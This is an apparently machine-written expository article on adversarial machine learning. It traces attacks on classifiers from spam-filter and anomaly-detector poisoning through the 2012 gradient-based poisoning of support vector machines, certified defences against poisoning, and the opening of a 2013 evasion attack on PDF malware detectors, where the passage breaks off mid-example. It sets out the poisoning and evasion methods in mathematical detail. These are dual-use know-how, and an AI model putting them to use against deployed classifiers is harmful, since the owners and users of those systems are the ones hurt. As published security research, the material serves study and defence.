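# From poisoning support vector machines to adversarial examples on deep networks: how research on attacking machine learning changed its subject

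## Support vector machines, neural networks and two ways to attack a classifier

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Most attacks are either poisoning or evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at test time so that an already trained model misclassifies it. Such inputs have usually been called adversarial examples since 2013.

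Computer security researchers worked on both attacks during the 2000s, mostly against spam filters and intrusion detectors. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov applied poisoning to the support vector machine, one of the most popular classifiers in security at the time. Within about three years, most attention had shifted to adversarial examples against deep neural networks that recognise images.

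### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a class. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns "spam" or "legitimate". The classifier receives each input as a list of numbers, called features. An email's features might count how often certain words occur, and an image's features can be the brightness of each pixel. Each input is then a point in feature space, which the classifier divides into regions along a decision boundary. The emails, files and programs themselves make up the problem space. An attacker may know which point in feature space would fool a classifier but be unable to build a working program with those features.

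To train a classifier, its designer collects a training set of examples with their correct labels and chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, the parameters. A loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, usually with zero for a perfect one. Training looks for the function with the smallest total loss on the n training examples:

f* = argmin Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. The designer then measures the error on a test set of examples not used in training. A low test error is a good guide to later performance only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls this assumption stationarity. An attacker can break it by tampering with either the training data or the later inputs.

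The gradient of a function lists how fast its value rises as each of its variables increases. Training often uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves them a small step in the opposite direction. Much of the later research relies on the fact that an attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient shows which features to change, and in which direction, to raise the loss fastest.

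### The support vector machine

In its simplest form a support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and takes the class from the sign of the total:

f(x) = sign(w·x + b)

A toy spam filter might have two features, the number of times an email contains "cheap" and the number of times it contains "meeting", with weights of +1 and −1 and b equal to zero. An email that contains "cheap" three times and "meeting" once scores 2, so the filter marks it as spam. The decision boundary is the straight line where the score is zero. With more features it becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane.

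Usually many lines will separate the training examples. The SVM picks the one that lies farthest from the nearest example, and that distance is the margin. If we scale the weights so that the nearest examples score exactly +1 and −1, the margin equals 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so a wide margin means small weights. Real data seldom separate cleanly, and the "soft-margin" SVM therefore lets some examples violate the margin at a price. With the label y = +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, the price is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). A spam message that scores 2 costs nothing. One that scores 0 costs 1, and one that scores −1, on the wrong side of the line, costs 2. Training minimises

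½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where the penalty C sets the rate of exchange between a wide margin and few violations. A large C makes the boundary follow the training examples closely, bad ones included.

In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) write the same problem with "slack variables" instead of the hinge loss. They express the best weight vector as a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, in which every αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Examples beyond the margin have α = 0, and the designer could delete any of them without moving the boundary. The remaining examples determine the boundary. Many textbooks call all of these support vectors, but Biggio and colleagues use that name only for examples exactly on the margin and call those that violate it error vectors. A poisoned point affects the boundary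 only if it ends up with a non-zero α, and C caps the weight that any one point can have.

A straight boundary is often a poor fit. Suppose the examples lie along a line, with one class at −2 and 2 and the other at 0. No single cut separates them. If we give each example a second coordinate, its square, the points become (−2, 4), (2, 4) and (0, 0), and a horizontal line at height 2 divides them. Back on the original line that boundary is a pair of cuts, at about −1.41 and 1.41. A kernel gives the same result without writing out the new coordinates. The SVM's training and its predictions use the examples only through inner products between pairs of them, so the designer can replace each inner product with a similarity function κ(x, z) that equals the inner product in the richer space. The classifier becomes

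f(x) = sign(Σᵢ αᵢyᵢκ(xᵢ, x) + b)

and its boundary can curve, though the mathematics of training stays that of a straight one. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, whose value is 1 for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart.

### What a neural network does differently

The designer of an SVM chooses the features and the kernel before training begins, whereas a neural network learns its own features. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as max(0, z), to each sum. The last layer is typically a linear classifier much like the one above, applied to the features that the earlier layers compute.

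A neural network can also separate the three points on a line. Two units in the first layer can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The next layer adds them to get the distance from zero, and a threshold of 1 then separates the classes. Gradient descent can find suitable weights, so nobody has to choose squares or distances as features beforehand. A deep network learns features in many layers, with later features building on earlier ones.

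This freedom makes the result of training harder to predict. The SVM's training problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. A network's loss surface has many valleys, and the result depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples. This makes a poisoning attack harder to plan, since the attacker has to predict what training will produce. Evasion is affected much less, because the chain rule of calculus, which carries the gradient back through the layers to every weight during training, can also carry it to the input.

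### Two moments of attack, and what the attacker has to work with

The toy filter is open to both attacks. A spammer can evade it by adding the word "meeting" three more times to the email that scored 2, which lowers the score to −1 and lets the message pass. To poison the filter, the spammer sends junk mail full of the word "meeting". The filter's owner correctly labels the junk as spam and retrains the filter. The weight on "meeting" rises, and genuine mail about meetings starts to go to the spam folder.

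Barreno and colleagues sorted such attacks along three axes. The axis of influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory ones, which leave training alone and probe or exploit the finished classifier. Poisoning is causative; evasion is the main exploratory attack. The axis of security violation separates attacks on integrity, which let hostile input through, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors of all kinds that the system becomes useless. Specificity, the remaining axis, runs from targeted attacks on one input or a few to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, later revised the scheme and illustrated it with a spam filter:

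| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Mis-train the filter so that a coming spam campaign passes | Mis-train the filter so that it blocks ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | Disguise spam so that the filter passes it | Forge the victim's address on spam, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

In their example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message made from much the same words in a different order. A filter that only checks which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages, so if it trains on the harmless one, it learns to let the spam through.

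Later researchers described the attacker more fully. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) does so in terms of goal, knowledge and capability. It keeps integrity and availability as categories of goal and adds privacy, meaning theft of information about the system, its users or its data. It also distinguishes attacks on a specific victim from attacks meant to cause a specific error, such as making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The 2006 taxonomy uses "targeted" for the first kind, while some work on deep networks uses it for the second.

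An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four. This is seldom realistic, but it gives the designer a worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli place gray-box attacks in between. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but has neither the training data nor the parameters. An attacker without the parameters can collect similar data, train a surrogate model to imitate the target, attack the surrogate, and hope that the result also fools the target. An attack that fools both models is said to transfer. Biggio and Roli caution that even a "black-box" attacker is rarely completely ignorant, since anyone who attacks an image classifier already knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what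 sort of pictures it was trained on.

Capability is what the attacker can change, and by how much. Malicious code must still work after the change, and a spam message must still promote its product. Researchers often express the limit as a perturbation budget, the largest distance allowed between the original input and the altered one. They commonly use three measures of distance. Suppose an attacker changes the brightness of an image's three pixels from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The changes are 0.1, 0 and −0.2.

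- The l1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3.
- The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04), or about 0.22.
- The l∞ ("l-infinity") distance is the largest single change, 0.2.

If the attacker had instead changed every pixel by 0.1, the l1 distance would still be 0.3, but the l2 distance would drop to about 0.17 and the l∞ distance to 0.1. The choice of distance therefore determines which attacks count as small. The three distances differ more in larger images. In a 28 by 28 pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an l∞ distance of 0.1, an l2 distance of 2.8 and an l1 distance of 78.4.

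### Attacks on spam filters and anomaly detectors, 2004–2010

Biggio and Roli date the first seminal work in the field to 2004, but it had forerunners. The survey by Barreno and colleagues includes a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li about learners whose training data an attacker partly controls. An attacker who controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples can in general prevent the learner from keeping its error rate below ε; for a 10% error rate, about 9% of the data is enough. The survey also lists attacks from 2002 in which researchers rewrote exploits so that their sequences of system calls passed an intrusion detector. The 2004 work was new in explicitly calculating the attacker's best move against a trained classifier.

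Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, made that calculation for naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam filters. Naive Bayes gives each word a score for how strongly it points to spam and adds the scores up. Each change to a message carries a penalty, and the attacker wants to bring the total score below the threshold with the lowest total penalty. If the attacker can only add words, and each carries the same penalty, the best strategy is to add the words that point most strongly to legitimate mail, in order, until the message passes. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to a message. A filter that Dalvi and colleagues built to anticipate this attacker missed only 93, but they designed it with knowledge of the attacker's penalties and strategy, just as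 the attacker had full knowledge of the original filter.

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. They asked how far an attacker could get with queries alone, for example by sending messages to a test account and noting which ones arrive. Their attacker starts from a legitimate email that passes the filter and works back towards the desired spam. At each step the attacker undoes one of the differences between the two, or replaces two differences with one, and keeps the change if the message still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that for a linear filter with yes-or-no features, the final message needs at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. They tested the method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter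 and the word list, and took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries. These medians exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point. The attack changed few words, but it needed so many test messages that a mail provider might well notice.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned a real spam filter, the popular open-source program SpamBayes, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that the attacker's emails would enter the training set correctly labelled as spam. Because SpamBayes scores each word separately, adding a word to an attack email never weakens the attack, so the best attack email contains every word the victim might receive. When each attack email contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, controlling 1% of the training messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate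 mail. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the emails were so long that at 2% of the messages they held over six times as many words as all the other training mail combined. Nelson and colleagues also found a defence that caught every one of these emails in a small trial, by testing whether training on a message made the filter worse. The same defence failed against a "focused" attack, in which the attacker guesses some of the words in a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, and poisons only those words.

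The other targets were anomaly detectors, which build a model of normal activity and flag whatever departs from it. An attacker gains by shifting that model. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector for traffic on a backbone network. It used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which traffic varies most, and treated variation along them as normal. Their attacker sent erratic junk traffic along one route during the training week, which turned those directions towards the route, and flooded it the week after. With 10% extra traffic on the affected links, the share of floods that the detector missed rose from 4% to 24%. When the attacker poisoned the detector more slowly, increasing the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, it missed half of the floods. Rubinstein, Nelson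 and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, evaluated poisoning against this kind of detector at greater length and presented a defence.

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives the most exact result before 2012, for the simplest model. It analyses a detector that keeps the mean of the last n data points and flags any point more than an l2 distance r from it. The attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit that lies outside the ball of radius r around the mean. The best strategy is to place each poisoned point on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the exploit, so that the detector accepts the point and the mean moves by r/n. Moving the mean by 3r therefore takes 3n points, but it would take at least 19n if the detector kept all its old data.

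That holds if the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a fraction ν, the honest points keep pulling the centre back, and the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. The limit is about 0.05 of a radius for ν = 5% and a quarter of a radius for ν = 20%. The attacker can then reach an exploit just beyond the edge of the ball, but not one far outside it. Few later results on poisoning give the defender such a firm guarantee.

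Nelson had worked on the attacks on SpamBayes and on the traffic detector, and Laskov on the analysis of the detector that keeps a mean. Both wrote *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* with Biggio in 2012, and the paper adopts the earlier division into causative and exploratory attacks. The models in the earlier work were simple enough that a researcher could work out a good attack almost directly, because word scores add up and a mean moves in proportion to a new point's distance from it. That doesn't work for an SVM, because moving a single training point can change which of the other points are support vectors, and this can change the whole boundary.

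## The 2012 poisoning attack on support vector machines

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes an attacker who can add a point to an SVM's training set and wants the retrained classifier to make as many mistakes as possible on ordinary inputs. In a talk summarised in AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), Biggio recalled that he, Nelson and Laskov wanted to know whether poisoning could work against a model closer to the state of the art than the simple ones in earlier work. They chose SVMs because these were popular and had a solid theory, which the attack uses heavily.

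### One optimisation problem inside another

Write f(x) for the SVM's score before taking its sign. The attacker picks a label y_c for the poisoned point, keeps it fixed, and searches for the features x_c. To measure the harm, the attacker also collects a validation set, a separate batch of labelled examples from the same distribution as the training data, and adds up the hinge loss on it:

maximise L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖf(xₖ))

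where f is the SVM trained on the clean data plus (x_c, y_c)

The attack uses the hinge loss because it changes gradually as x_c moves. The number of misclassified examples would be a more direct measure, but it changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

This is bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The outer problem is the attacker's search for x_c. The inner problem is the SVM's training, which the attacker cannot skip because each x_c leads to a different f. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known efficient method always finds the best answer. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov therefore settled for a local maximum, found by gradient ascent.

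A small example shows what one poisoned point can do. Suppose the training set has two points on a line, −1 labelled negative and +1 labelled positive, and C = 1. The SVM learns f(x) = x and puts a weight α of ½ on each point. The attacker then adds the point 2 with a negative label. No single threshold can separate +1 from both −1 and 2, and the SVM minimizes its objective by misclassifying +1. The weights α become 1/3 for −1, 1 for +1 and 2/3 for the poisoned point, so w = 1/3 + 1 − 4/3 = 0. With b = −1, the score is −1 everywhere, so the classifier labels every input negative. If half the test data are positive, its error rises from 0 to 50%.

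The poisoned point's effect depends on its position, up to a limit. At −2 it lies beyond the margin on its own side and changes nothing. At −0.5 it moves the boundary from 0 to 0.25. Anywhere from 1 upwards it produces the same constant classifier. In a set this small, a label flip that adds a copy of +1 with a negative label therefore does as much harm as an optimised point, so the gradient is only worth computing on larger problems.

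### Deriving the gradient

Moving the poisoned point x_c changes the validation loss in two ways. It changes the term that x_c contributes to every score, and, when the SVM is retrained, it also changes the weights of the other training points and the constant b. The second effect is hard to predict without retraining the SVM for every possible direction of movement.

Let Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ), where κ is the kernel, and for any example i let

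gᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ) − 1 = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼαⱼ + yᵢb − 1

Because SVM training is convex, a solution is optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of equations and inequalities called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They sort the training points into three groups:

| Group | Weight | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | α = 0 | g > 0, beyond the margin |
| Margin points | 0 < α < C | g = 0, on the margin |
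| Error points | α = C | g < 0, violating the margin |

A further condition, Σⱼ yⱼαⱼ = 0, requires the two classes to carry equal total weight.

The loss on a validation example is max(0, −gₖ), so only examples with gₖ < 0 count. Let ∂ stand for the rate of change as the attacker moves one coordinate of x_c, and let the subscript s stand for all the margin points together. The product rule gives

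∂gₖ = α_c ∂Q_kc + Q_ks ∂α_s + yₖ ∂b

The first term is the direct effect of moving the poisoned point. The other two are the SVM's response, and the KKT conditions determine them. If the movement is small enough, every training point stays in its group. Reserve points keep a weight of 0 and error points a weight of C, so only the margin points' weights can change. Those points must also stay on the margin, so their g stays at zero. Differentiating these two facts gives a set of linear equations:

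Q_ss ∂α_s + y_s ∂b = −α_c ∂Q_sc

y_s·∂α_s = 0

There is one equation for each margin point plus one for the balance between the classes, and there are equally many unknowns. With v = Q_ss⁻¹y_s and ζ = y_s·v, the solution is

∂α_s = −α_c (Q_ss⁻¹ − vvᵀ/ζ) ∂Q_sc

∂b = −(α_c/ζ) v·∂Q_sc

These equations are exact as long as the poisoned point is itself an error point, with its weight fixed at C. A mislabelled point deep inside the opposite class usually is. Putting the solution back into the product rule gives the gradient of the loss:

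∂L = −α_c Σₖ (Mₖ ∂Q_sc + ∂Q_kc), with Mₖ = −Q_ks(Q_ss⁻¹ − vvᵀ/ζ) − yₖvᵀ/ζ

where the sum covers the validation examples with gₖ < 0. The 2012 paper and the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues both print this formula without the leading minus sign, although their definition of the loss requires it. Anyone who coded the printed version literally would move the point in the direction that helps the defender.

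The only remaining ingredient is the derivative of the kernel with respect to x_c, which is easy to write down for the common choices:

- For the linear kernel, xᵢ·x_c, it is xᵢ.
- For the polynomial kernel, (xᵢ·x_c + R)^d, it is d(xᵢ·x_c + R)^(d−1) xᵢ.
- For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²), it is 2γκ(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c).

The attacker can thus modify the input directly even when the decision boundary is curved. Earlier attacks on kernel methods, including Kloft and Laskov's, placed the poisoned point in the kernel's feature space. But an attacker has to submit an actual input, and usually has no practical way to find one that maps to a chosen point in that space.

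Four points in the plane can show both the direct effect and the response. Let C = 1. A negative example at (−1, 0) and a positive one at (1, 0) lie on the margin. Two error points lie at the origin, a genuine positive example and the attacker's copy of it with a negative label. The score is then f(x) = x₁, the horizontal coordinate. If the attacker moves the copy right by a distance s, the direct effect lowers the horizontal weight by s, but in response the weights of the two margin points each rise by s/2 and restore it, so the classifier does not change. If the attacker moves the copy up by t instead, the margin points cannot compensate, because both have a vertical coordinate of zero. The score becomes x₁ − t·x₂ and the boundary tilts. With t = 0.8, the score of a positive validation example at (0.5, 1) falls from 0.5 to −0.3, so the SVM misclassifies it.

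### The algorithm

The full attack is short:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy a point from the class under attack and flip its label.
3. Update the SVM to include the poisoned point.
4. Compute the gradient on the validation set and move the point a small fixed distance in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the validation loss stops rising by more than a set threshold.

For step 3, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used an incremental method that Cauwenberghs and Poggio had published in 2001, which adjusts an existing SVM solution when a point is added. The derivation above also borrows from this method. The steps have to be small because the gradient is valid only while every training point stays in its group, and there is no quick way to compute how far the poisoned point can move before one changes group. The starting point also matters because every term of the gradient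 contains α_c, which is zero for a reserve point. If the poisoned point moves beyond the margin on its own side, it becomes a reserve point, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, calls this technique implicit differentiation. It requires training to end at a solution determined by the optimality conditions, which training a deep network does not guarantee. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes how other researchers extended the bilevel attack to more convex classifiers, and later to neural networks by differentiating back through the training steps.

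### Results on synthetic points and handwritten digits

The first experiment used two-dimensional artificial data. The two classes followed Gaussian distributions centred on (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with 25 training points and 500 validation points per class. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also retrained the SVM with the poisoned point at positions all over the surrounding square, so that they could compare the algorithm's path with the true loss across that area.

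With a linear kernel, the attack moved the poisoned point to the corner of the box that limited its feature values. Without such a limit, the point has no best position, because the SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training points, and a point with weight C changes it more the farther out it lies. A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of any single point. With that kernel, the algorithm stopped at a local maximum of the loss, which also happened to give the highest classification error on the map.

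The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, each time with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began by flipping the label of a randomly chosen image, so the first point on each error curve shows the effect of mislabelling alone. Optimising the image then raised the error much further.

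The poisoned images also visibly changed to look more like the class whose label they carried. The foot of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1, the lower part of the 9 grew rounder like that of an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise that suggested a 0.

The one-image result is the best-known number from the paper, but it is a favourable one. In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues say they ran the algorithm from five starting images and kept the best outcome. When they added several points one after another, without restarts, and averaged over random training sets, poisoned points had to make up 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. An attacker who has the training data can also run the restarts, so the one-image figure is attainable. The averages are a better guide to the effect of a typical poisoned point, though results varied a lot between runs.

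### How far the assumptions hold

The attacker in these experiments controls the label of the poisoned point. The 2012 paper calls this an important practical limitation, since a spam filter takes its labels from its users, and a spammer cannot make them mark a message as legitimate. The attack on SpamBayes avoided this problem because it used correct labels. But some systems do let outsiders supply labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; journal version from the mid-2010s) gives the examples of a shared spam filter in which the attacker has an account, and of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asked its users to confirm its verdicts.

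The attacker also knows the whole training set. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* calls this generally unrealistic and presents the result as a worst case. It suggests that a real attacker could collect similar data and poison a surrogate, but neither the 2012 paper nor the 2014 chapter tests this. Later researchers did, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* reports that such attacks transferred successfully to logistic classifiers, among other targets.

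Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether an attack on a linear classifier needs bilevel optimisation at all. Their method takes a separate sample, finds the region where examples of one class are most densely packed, and places poisoned points there with the other class's label. It never retrains the target or uses its training data. This position is far from the best one for the attacker's true objective. Yet on MNIST, with 400 training images, the method hurt linear SVMs about as much as the 2012 attack, and sometimes more when C was large. In the small example above, a flipped copy also did all the harm possible. For linear SVMs, the lasting value of the 2012 derivation may be more in its formulation, which other researchers could apply to other models and goals, than in the attack it produced.

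The training sets had only 100 images each, so one poisoned point was about 1% of the data. Each image also had 784 pixels, and there were at most about 100 margin points. That left hundreds of directions in which no margin point could compensate for the attacker's move, like the vertical direction in the four-point example. A single point would probably matter much less among thousands of images, but the 2012 paper gives no results at that scale.

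The method works in feature space, so it produces a set of feature values. For digits the features are the pixels, so the result is already a usable image. For emails and programs, the attacker would still have to construct a real email or program with those feature values, and "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" leaves open how to do that.

### Attacks that only flip labels

Xiao and colleagues studied a different attacker, who can flip up to L training labels but cannot alter any features. They built on label-flipping attacks that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had published in 2011 and Xiao's group in 2012. Choosing the most damaging set of flips is again NP-hard, so they compared several heuristics. One treats each label as a continuous number between two bounds, differentiates the same KKT conditions with respect to the labels, uses gradient ascent, and turns the largest changes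 into flips. Another looks for flips that rotate the boundary as far as possible. The most damaging heuristic, which is also the slowest, grows clusters of flips that do more harm together.

On an artificial problem with a curved boundary and 200 training points, the attack raised the test error of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel from 2.5% to 21.75% by flipping 10% of the labels. On real data sets with 500 examples, it brought the error close to 50%, the level of guessing, by flipping 20% of the labels. When labels were flipped at random instead, the error hardly reached 30%.

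A bounded kernel such as the Gaussian gives little protection against label flipping. It had looked like a promising defence because statisticians had shown that it limits the influence of any one point, and it does stop an attacker from gaining by moving a point ever farther away. But flipping a label doesn't move the point. Xiao and colleagues found that the kernel's curved boundary could even make the classifier more vulnerable, because a few well-chosen flips can bend it.

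### Filters and certificates

An attack algorithm shows how much harm one method can do, but a defense that withstands it may still fail against a cleverer attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for an upper limit on the damage from any attack within a given budget.

Their defender first throws out suspicious training points and then trains an SVM on the rest. One filter removes points too far from the centre of their class. Another measures the distance only along the line that joins the two class centres. Suppose the attacker may add εn poisoned points to n clean ones, and F is the set of points that pass the filters. For any model θ, the worst the attacker can do is to put every poisoned point at the single allowed position where θ has the highest loss. The average loss then cannot exceed

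U(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y) over (x, y) in F

where the sum runs over the clean data. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned points together, so its loss is no higher than U(θ) for any θ that the attacker or defender cares to name. The smallest value of U is therefore a ceiling on every attack at once. Steinhardt and colleagues find it by alternating between the worst point for the current model and a small improvement of the model against that point. The points collected along the way are themselves an attack, and its strength shows how tight the ceiling is.

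The ceiling applies to the training loss. It also holds approximately for the test loss if the training set is large enough and the filters don't remove too many useful clean points. Computing it requires clean data, so it is for testing a design in advance.

They applied the method to the MNIST digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images. They first let the defender filter the data using the true class centres, which no real defender knows. Even with poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and the certified limit was 7%. A gradient attack like the one from 2012 did worse than their own, apparently because it got stuck in local optima. So the dramatic 2012 results on the same kind of images depended on the absence of any filter, and probably also on the small training sets.

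The filters gave less protection in two other tests. On 25,000 film reviews from the website IMDB, described by which of about 90,000 words they contain, 3% of poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the same idealised filters. So many words are irrelevant to a review's verdict that an attacker can easily build harmful points that look normal. The digits also became vulnerable when the filters had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, as a real defender's would. The poisoned points shifted the estimated centre, which rotated the filter so that it let in points it would originally have rejected. The certificate still held up to about 5% of poison, but with 30% the error rose from 1% to 40%.

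Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed attacks to evade five common filters. None of the existing attacks they tested got past the filters, but their new ones did. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. They worked partly by placing many poisoned points at a few positions, since a filter that looks for isolated points does not flag a point with close neighbours. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for a two-class SVM, an attack using only two positions can match any attack that uses more.

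One of their attacks uses the KKT conditions in the opposite direction from the 2012 paper. The attacker first chooses a classifier with high test error that still fits the training data fairly well, and then solves for poisoned points that make this classifier optimal. The attacker therefore doesn't have to follow the SVM's response step by step.

The follow-ups disagree about whether stronger regularisation, which in an SVM means a smaller C, is a defence. It limits the weight of each point, and Cinà and colleagues found that SVMs with C = 1 resisted poisoning better than SVMs with C = 100. Koh and colleagues warn that it can also make a classifier more vulnerable, because the classifier is less able to fit the few poisoned points without making its other predictions worse. Their attack differs in that it also has to get past a filter, and a defender cannot safely choose C from either result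 alone.

More recent work uses the 2012 paper's central device for defence. If the KKT conditions can replace the inner training problem, checking whether any permitted poisoning could change a given prediction becomes a single optimisation problem. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* did this for poisoned features, with some approximation. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) did it for flipped labels without approximation, by rewriting the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, for which fast commercial solvers exist. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) reduced the computation for label flips to polynomial time.

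These certificates apply to neural networks indirectly. An infinitely wide network trained with a soft-margin loss changes during training in the same way as an SVM with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. This kernel compares two inputs by how similarly they would change the network's parameters. A guarantee for that SVM therefore also holds for a sufficiently wide network.

### The 2022 award

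The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2012. In 2022 it won the conference's Test of Time award, which goes to a paper from ten years earlier that has had significant impact. According to AIhub, the committee called it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning attacks, and judged that it had started the thorough investigation of the problem and inspired much later work. Attacks on spam filters and traffic detectors came before it, so "one of the earliest" is accurate. ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022) page also lists two honourable mentions from the 2012 conference, including a paper by Quoc Le and colleagues at Stanford and Google, who had trained a very large neural network to find its own features in unlabelled images.

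## The 2013 evasion attack on PDF malware detectors

By 2010, attacks on spam filters had shown that linear classifiers are easy to evade. Biggio and Roli recall a growing belief at the time that nonlinear classifiers were harder to evade. A detector of malicious PDF files seemed to confirm this in 2013, but a gradient-based attack disproved it later that year.

### A detector that seemed almost immune

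A PDF file can carry code that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) built a detector that looks at how the file is organised and ignores the code. A PDF is roughly a tree of objects, and each of the detector's 6,087 features records whether a particular path through the tree is present. The path /Pages/Count suggests that a file is legitimate, while /OpenAction/JS, which runs JavaScript when the file opens, suggests that it is malicious. An SVM with a Gaussian, or radial basis function (RBF), kernel caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files and raised 10 false alarms on about 90,000 legitimate ones.

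Šrndić and Laskov then tried to evade their own system. They assumed that the attacker knows the model and can add content to a file but cannot remove any, since that might break the exploit. A decision tree, which they tested as an alternative to the SVM, was trivial to evade. A linear SVM took moderate effort, mainly adding the features with the most negative weights. The example that had evaded the linear SVM failed against the RBF SVM, so they turned to mimicry. They took the legitimate file that the classifier was most confident about and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious test files. The number of files that the RBF SVM missed rose from 28 to 30. The same attack on a linear SVM succeeded about half the time. (Šrndić and Laskov give the success rate against the RBF SVM as 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%.)

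They had no mathematical explanation for this result, but they credited the kernel. They thought the features the attacker controls are only loosely related to the ones the classifier uses, which are produced by a nonlinear transformation that is hard to invert. They also suggested that the easier a model is to explain, the easier it is to evade.

The experiment could not answer the question because its attack suited linear models. In a linear model, each added feature changes the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the file contains. But in an RBF SVM, the effect of one change depends on all the others, so an attacker has to work out which changes help at each step. The mimicry attack used the classifier only to choose which file to copy, not to select individual changes.

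A small example shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose a classifier has two features and two support vectors, a malicious file at (1, 0) and a legitimate one at (0, 1), and gives a file x the score

g(x) = exp(−‖x − (1, 0)‖²) − exp(−‖x − (0, 1)‖²) + 0.1

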